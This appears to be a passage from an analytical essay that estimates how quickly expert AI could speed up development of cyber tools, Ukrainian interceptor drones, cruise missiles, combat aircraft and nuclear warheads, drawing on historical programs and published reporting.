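A cyber tool is software that breaks into an enemy's computers to spy on or disable them. It needs no factory or materials, and copies are free. Nearly all the work is design and testing on computers, so this is the class of weapon where Hegseth's "hours" could be literally true.

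The best precedent for speed is a criminal cyberattack, WannaCry. On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack software that most experts believe came from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later someone used part of it in WannaCry, a program that spread around the world by itself and locked the computers of many British hospitals. The attackers started from a finished component, as the GBU-28 team did with its gun barrels. AI that could write and check the rest of the code in an afternoon might have cut the four weeks to a few days.

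Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years to develop. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment, reportedly tested the program on real centrifuges, and had to get it into a plant with no internet connection. AI would speed up the programming, and perhaps the study of the equipment, but it wouldn't obtain centrifuges for testing or carry a memory stick into the plant. The upper estimate of a year is for targets of this kind.

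Cyber tools also become less useful as defenders fix the weaknesses they exploit. Microsoft issued a fix for the weakness behind WannaCry a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and WannaCry worked only on machines without the fix. If defenders have AI as good as the attackers', they can find and close weaknesses as fast as attackers discover them, and a tool that took a day to write may be useful for only a week. Such weapons are hard to stockpile, so producing new ones every few days would not necessarily put either side further ahead.

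### Small drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that weapon generations could take months. The Strategist, an Australian defense policy site, reports how long new battlefield technology stayed in service there before being replaced.

| Period | Time in service |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 7 months |
| 2023 | 5 to 6 months |
| 2024 | 3 to 4 months |
| Early 2025 | 4 to 6 weeks |

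That is a fivefold to sevenfold reduction in about three years, and it started before AI could do much engineering. After repeated visits, Ryan writes in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* that "every six months it is a different war".

The table gives the time between replacements, which can be much shorter than the time it takes to develop a replacement. If each new version takes 15 weeks to develop, three teams that start five weeks apart can deliver one every five weeks. In Ukraine, more than 20 companies work on interceptor drones alone, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Enemy countermeasures also shorten the time between replacements. When jamming or a new tactic defeats a drone, its service life ends whether or not the replacement is any better. The Lowy Institute describes how Russian units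 learned to counter Ukrainian interceptor teams.

Most of these replacements were therefore new versions. Interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, come closer to a new generation. Daily Pioneer's *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* reports that Ukraine had few ways to stop Shahed attack drones when Russia began launching them in the autumn of 2022. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy set a production target for interceptors in July 2025. By 7 January 2026 output was 1,500 a day, according to *How Ukraine Started 2026 With Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* from the state-backed UNITED24 Media. Just Security, an American law and policy site, puts output at up to 1,000 a day. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026), citing figures from *The Economist*, reports that Ukraine destroyed a record 1,704 Shaheds that January, 70 percent of them with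 interceptors.

Ukraine went from a government target to a new main defense in about six months, faster than any of the crash programs except the GBU-28. Counting from the first Shaheds, it took more than three years, longer than the atomic bomb took. The six-month figure is a better guide to the pace of a crash program, but it leaves out the earlier work of units that had tried hunting drones with ordinary drones and had learned what worked before the government set its target.

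Production kept growing. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026) reports that, according to defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, the army received twice as many interceptors in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025. That is six times the 2025 monthly average. For drones of every kind, the Australian Army Research Centre says seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 in 2022, while KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) puts the country's capacity at 10 million a year. If that is a 2,000-fold increase over three years, production doubled every 3.3 months, several times faster than in the American machine-tool industry after 1939. But the 10 million figure is capacity, which is higher than output, and Ukrainian firms mostly assembled motors, cameras and circuit boards that factories elsewhere, largely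 in China, were already making.

Four conditions made this possible. First, the interceptors are cheap. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* puts a typical one at about $2,300 and a Shahed at up to $50,000. The 22 successful trials that demonstrate 90 percent reliability would cost about $51,000 in interceptors, compared with perhaps $2 billion for a missile that costs $100 million per test. Second, commercial parts remove most of the need for tooling. Third, combat supplies targets every night, and crews such as one from the 127th Brigade test and adjust interceptors they built themselves. Fourth, people learn to fly them quickly. DroneXL describes a neurologist and a graphic designer training as interceptor pilots at a range north of Kyiv.

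A country at peace has only some of these conditions. It can buy cheap parts, but it doesn't face a hundred enemy targets a night. Administrative delays can undo the advantage even in wartime. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a volunteer group that supplies the Ukrainian army, told The Strategist that a mobile drone repair workshop took nine months to certify, although her group had written the certification rules.

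Production may no longer be what limits Ukraine's interceptors. At 1,000 to 1,500 a day, factories would have made 26 to 39 interceptors in January 2026 for each Shahed that one destroyed. This ratio doesn't measure accuracy, since many interceptors go to training, stocks and other targets, and many miss. Still, it suggests that radar coverage, pilots and weather mattered more by then than the number of drones. AI that steers the last part of the flight could ease the pilot shortage, but the semi-autonomous interceptors on sale cost more, and DroneXL says Wild Hornets' cheaper Sting was leading the field.

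In 2026 Russia forced another round of interceptor development by turning to faster jet-powered drones. Its launches of propeller-driven drones peaked in May at nearly 7,500, when Ukraine was stopping around 95 percent of them. Wild Hornets had begun work on a faster Sting early in the year, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Wild Hornets working on Sting 2.0 C-UAS interceptor*. The new version reached combat testing, at a price about 30 percent higher. In June the head of Ukraine's defense industry council told Janes, a defense publisher, that at least two companies were testing jet-powered interceptors. One had shot down a Russian drone, but not a jet-powered one. Small jet engines are harder to get than hobby motors, so jet-powered interceptors can rely less on the commercial supply that made the earlier round so quick.

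With expert AI, a new version could probably reach the front in two to eight weeks, because AI would make most of the software changes between trials. A new generation might take four months if suppliers have every part in stock, and a year if one part is scarce. New generations of small drones every few months are therefore close to possible in a large war.

### Cruise missiles

Germany gave the V-1 high priority on 19 June 1942 and first fired it at London on 13 June 1944, almost 24 months later. It was a simple, inaccurate missile with a sheet-metal body, and its engineers had no computers.

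A modern cruise missile has to find its target and survive air defenses, so it needs more testing. In the earlier hypothetical missile program, instant redesign and two fewer rounds of development flights cut the total from 41 months to 23. Cutting one more round and firing four missiles a month instead of two would leave nine months of development flights and five and a half of proof firings, about 15 months in all. Factory tooling could overlap with the tests. If the missile needed a new engine whose factory added a year to the 23 months, the total would be 35 months.

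A new version of a missile that keeps the same engine could take three to nine months. CoAspire's partner delivered 3D-printed missile fuselages in ten weeks, and a changed warhead or seeker might need only a few test flights. AI would help most with the paperwork and simulation that show which earlier test results still apply.

### Combat aircraft

Fury, an uncrewed fighter from the American company Anduril, has the best recent schedule. *Mutually automated destruction*, the Indian Express' reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that production began near Columbus, Ohio, in March 2026, three months early. The US Air Force had chosen Anduril in April 2024, and Fury first flew in October 2025. Fury therefore took 18 months from selection to first flight and 23 to the start of production, compared with seven months to first flight for the P-80 and 25 months to its 83rd aircraft. Fury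 had advantages over an entirely new fighter because it uses an existing business-jet engine and Anduril had bought the company that began the design.

If AI had halved the 18 months, production could have started after about 14 months. Building several squadrons and training their mechanics would take roughly another year, so two years is a reasonable lower limit for an uncrewed aircraft with an engine already on sale. A crewed fighter with a new engine would take far longer. The F-35's development contract dates from October 2001, and the first squadron was ready in July 2015. A crash program with expert AI might do it in eight years, though that is the least certain figure in the table.

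Fighter designers in China have warned about relying on AI too early. Zhang Xianzhe, a lead engineer at the Chengdu institute that develops the J-20 and J-36, wrote that AI output can contradict basic physics and design principles, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Вигадує характеристики та зброю*. A designer who relies on an invented figure for an enemy radar could introduce a serious defect before anyone draws the aircraft. The AI assumed for the table would make fewer such errors, but the radar's actual performance would still be secret.

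The claim that weapon generations could take months is stronger if software counts as the weapon. A squadron of uncrewed aircraft could receive new tactics overnight, and if the tactics were good enough, it would be clearly superior to a squadron with the same airframes and the old tactics. Hegseth's memo prepares for such updates by requiring program managers to buy systems whose components other companies can replace. The airframe would still limit range, speed and payload, so the gains would shrink after the first few updates.

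### Nuclear warheads

Williams's bespoke weapons are most plausible as variants like the B61-13. If AI prepared the analysis and paperwork, a similar bomb might take a year instead of 19 months.

A warhead with new nuclear parts needs a plant to make them and proof that they work. The Rocky Flats plant was running within about a year, but the new plant in South Carolina has a target date in the 2030s. The government could resume underground nuclear tests, but officials have long said that preparing one that produces good data would take two to three years. Developing the warhead in three years would be possible only if work on the plant, the design and the test site proceeded at the same time and nothing failed. The first atomic bomb took about that long, but a new weapon would have to be clearly better than ones designers have refined for 80 years.

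A new generation of warheads would have no obvious advantage over existing ones, which are already powerful enough for almost any target. A military would therefore get more from better missiles or more accurate guidance. That may be why Williams wants tailored warheads instead of a new generation.

### How Aschenbrenner's decisive lead fits

Aschenbrenner's case for a lead of "mere months" fits these estimates better than his broader forecast does. That case relies on superhuman hacking, small drone swarms and biological weapons, and he says the AI alone might be enough, even before its owner had deployed it widely. Hacking and small drones belong to the fastest classes in the table. A government with a six-month lead could have cyber tools that nobody else could match and perhaps one extra generation of small drones. It is unclear whether these would disable an opponent's submarines and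 missile crews, many of which have little connection to any network.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that the entire US arsenal will be obsolete by the early 2030s requires a faster pace. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, a rival would have around four years, which might be enough to replace drones, cruise missiles and some uncrewed aircraft. Submarines take longer. The Polaris fleet reached full size seven years after its first patrol. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close the gap, so his forecast depends on the industrial explosion as well as on fast research.

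He also compares the lead to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological advantage of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 dead. The coalition's weapons had been in service for years, the F-117 stealth aircraft since 1983 and the M1 tank since 1980, and crews had trained on them. A country that invented such weapons in 1990 would not have had them ready for the war. Stephen Biddle has also argued that Iraqi mistakes were as necessary to the result as the coalition's technology.

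### Routes that nobody has found

One objection to all these estimates is that they are based on what people achieved, and AI far beyond human ability might find routes with quite different bottlenecks. Plutonium removed the need to separate uranium isotopes, and the centrifuge would have made separation far cheaper if wartime teams had found the right layout. A 1942 estimate of the time to a bomb based on the speed of the electromagnetic plant would have missed both. Aschenbrenner says superintelligence will bring "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine".

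Epoch AI has a partial reply. If a billion AI systems, each as good as a top human expert, could build something in a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too, even if nobody can model them. If the expert-level systems could not, the estimate at least identifies which ability the smarter ones would need. On this view, the times in the table are upper limits, and the method doesn't estimate how much faster a smarter AI could be.

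In past programs, new routes to a weapon brought new delays. The plutonium route, for example, avoided uranium separation plants but required reactors. Each new route also needed measurements before anyone could rely on it. This is weak evidence about routes not yet found, because the sample includes only routes that people found, and found slowly. It doesn't show how many others exist, or whether some need only equipment that every university has.

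MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times more research effort by the end of the decade, because each discovery makes the next one harder and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. Their conservative forecast is that research effort will grow ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which appears to exceed the requirement by a factor of 1,000.

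The added factor of ten assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In the formula for sequential stages it can't, because the stages that thinking doesn't shorten cap the speedup, whether thinking becomes a thousand or ten million times more abundant. The two philosophers are right that thinking can also shorten some experimental stages by getting more out of each experiment, reusing old data and replacing some tests with simulation.

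The speedup depends mostly on how much proof people demand. Suppose AI designed the hypothetical missile so well that it needed only one round of development flights, which takes three months. With the usual 22 proof firings at two a month, the program would last 14 months, a speedup of 2.9. If commanders accepted four firings and trusted simulation for the rest, it would last five months, a speedup of 8.2. Four successes in a row demonstrate a reliability of only 50 percent, so the commanders would be relying almost entirely on the AI's predictions. That might be reasonable if those predictions had held up for a few years.

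MacAskill and Moorhouse's other reply is that progress is an average, so slow fields don't hold back the total. Mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. This defends their claim but makes it less useful for weapons development, because advances in mathematics can't make up for a late engine in a missile program.

### Skilled thought at every stage

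The other serious objection is that no crash program had enough good people. Los Alamos was short of first-rate physicists, and the aircraft companies were short of managers. A delay that looks physical in the records may have been a wait for someone competent to notice a problem or schedule a crane. If so, the hardware takes less time than the schedules of the 1940s suggest.

The Mark 14 torpedo is the clearest case for this view. With better thinking, the US Navy could have corrected the torpedo's faults perhaps ten times faster than it did. It already had the torpedoes, submarines and test ranges, and mainly needed to ask the right question.

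Ukraine also gives the objection some support. More than 20 competing companies, and crews who modify their own drones, put a great deal of thought into problems they saw up close, and the time between versions fell sharply. Much of that thought came from ordinary engineers and volunteers. AI could supply more of it to armies with fewer engineers and volunteers.

A test of abundant AI labor in a poor country has gone less well so far. The group in Yemen that Schneier wrote about wanted one of its missiles to fly more than 2,000 km, but there is no evidence that it fielded anything. This is only one case, and the AI of 2026 was doing software work and could not supply skilled thinking about everything else. We can therefore learn little from it about a rich country whose AI could advise every machinist.

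The best answer to the objection is to ask how much of an old schedule could have been avoidable waiting. On generous assumptions, faster design of the plants and the bomb would have cut the Manhattan Project from 35 months to about 24. If crews spent a third of those 24 months waiting for decisions, drawings or parts that better planning would have had ready, removing the waits would leave 16 months, a speedup of 2.2 over the original 35. If two thirds of the time was avoidable, eight months would remain, a speedup of 4.4. Building a bomb in three months would require nearly 90 percent of the 24 months to have been avoidable.

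Nobody knows what share of their time crews spent waiting for instructions, and this is the weakest point in the argument from history. The surviving accounts give the dates when plants started and finished, but not how many hours the crews at Hanford worked at full speed and how many they spent waiting.
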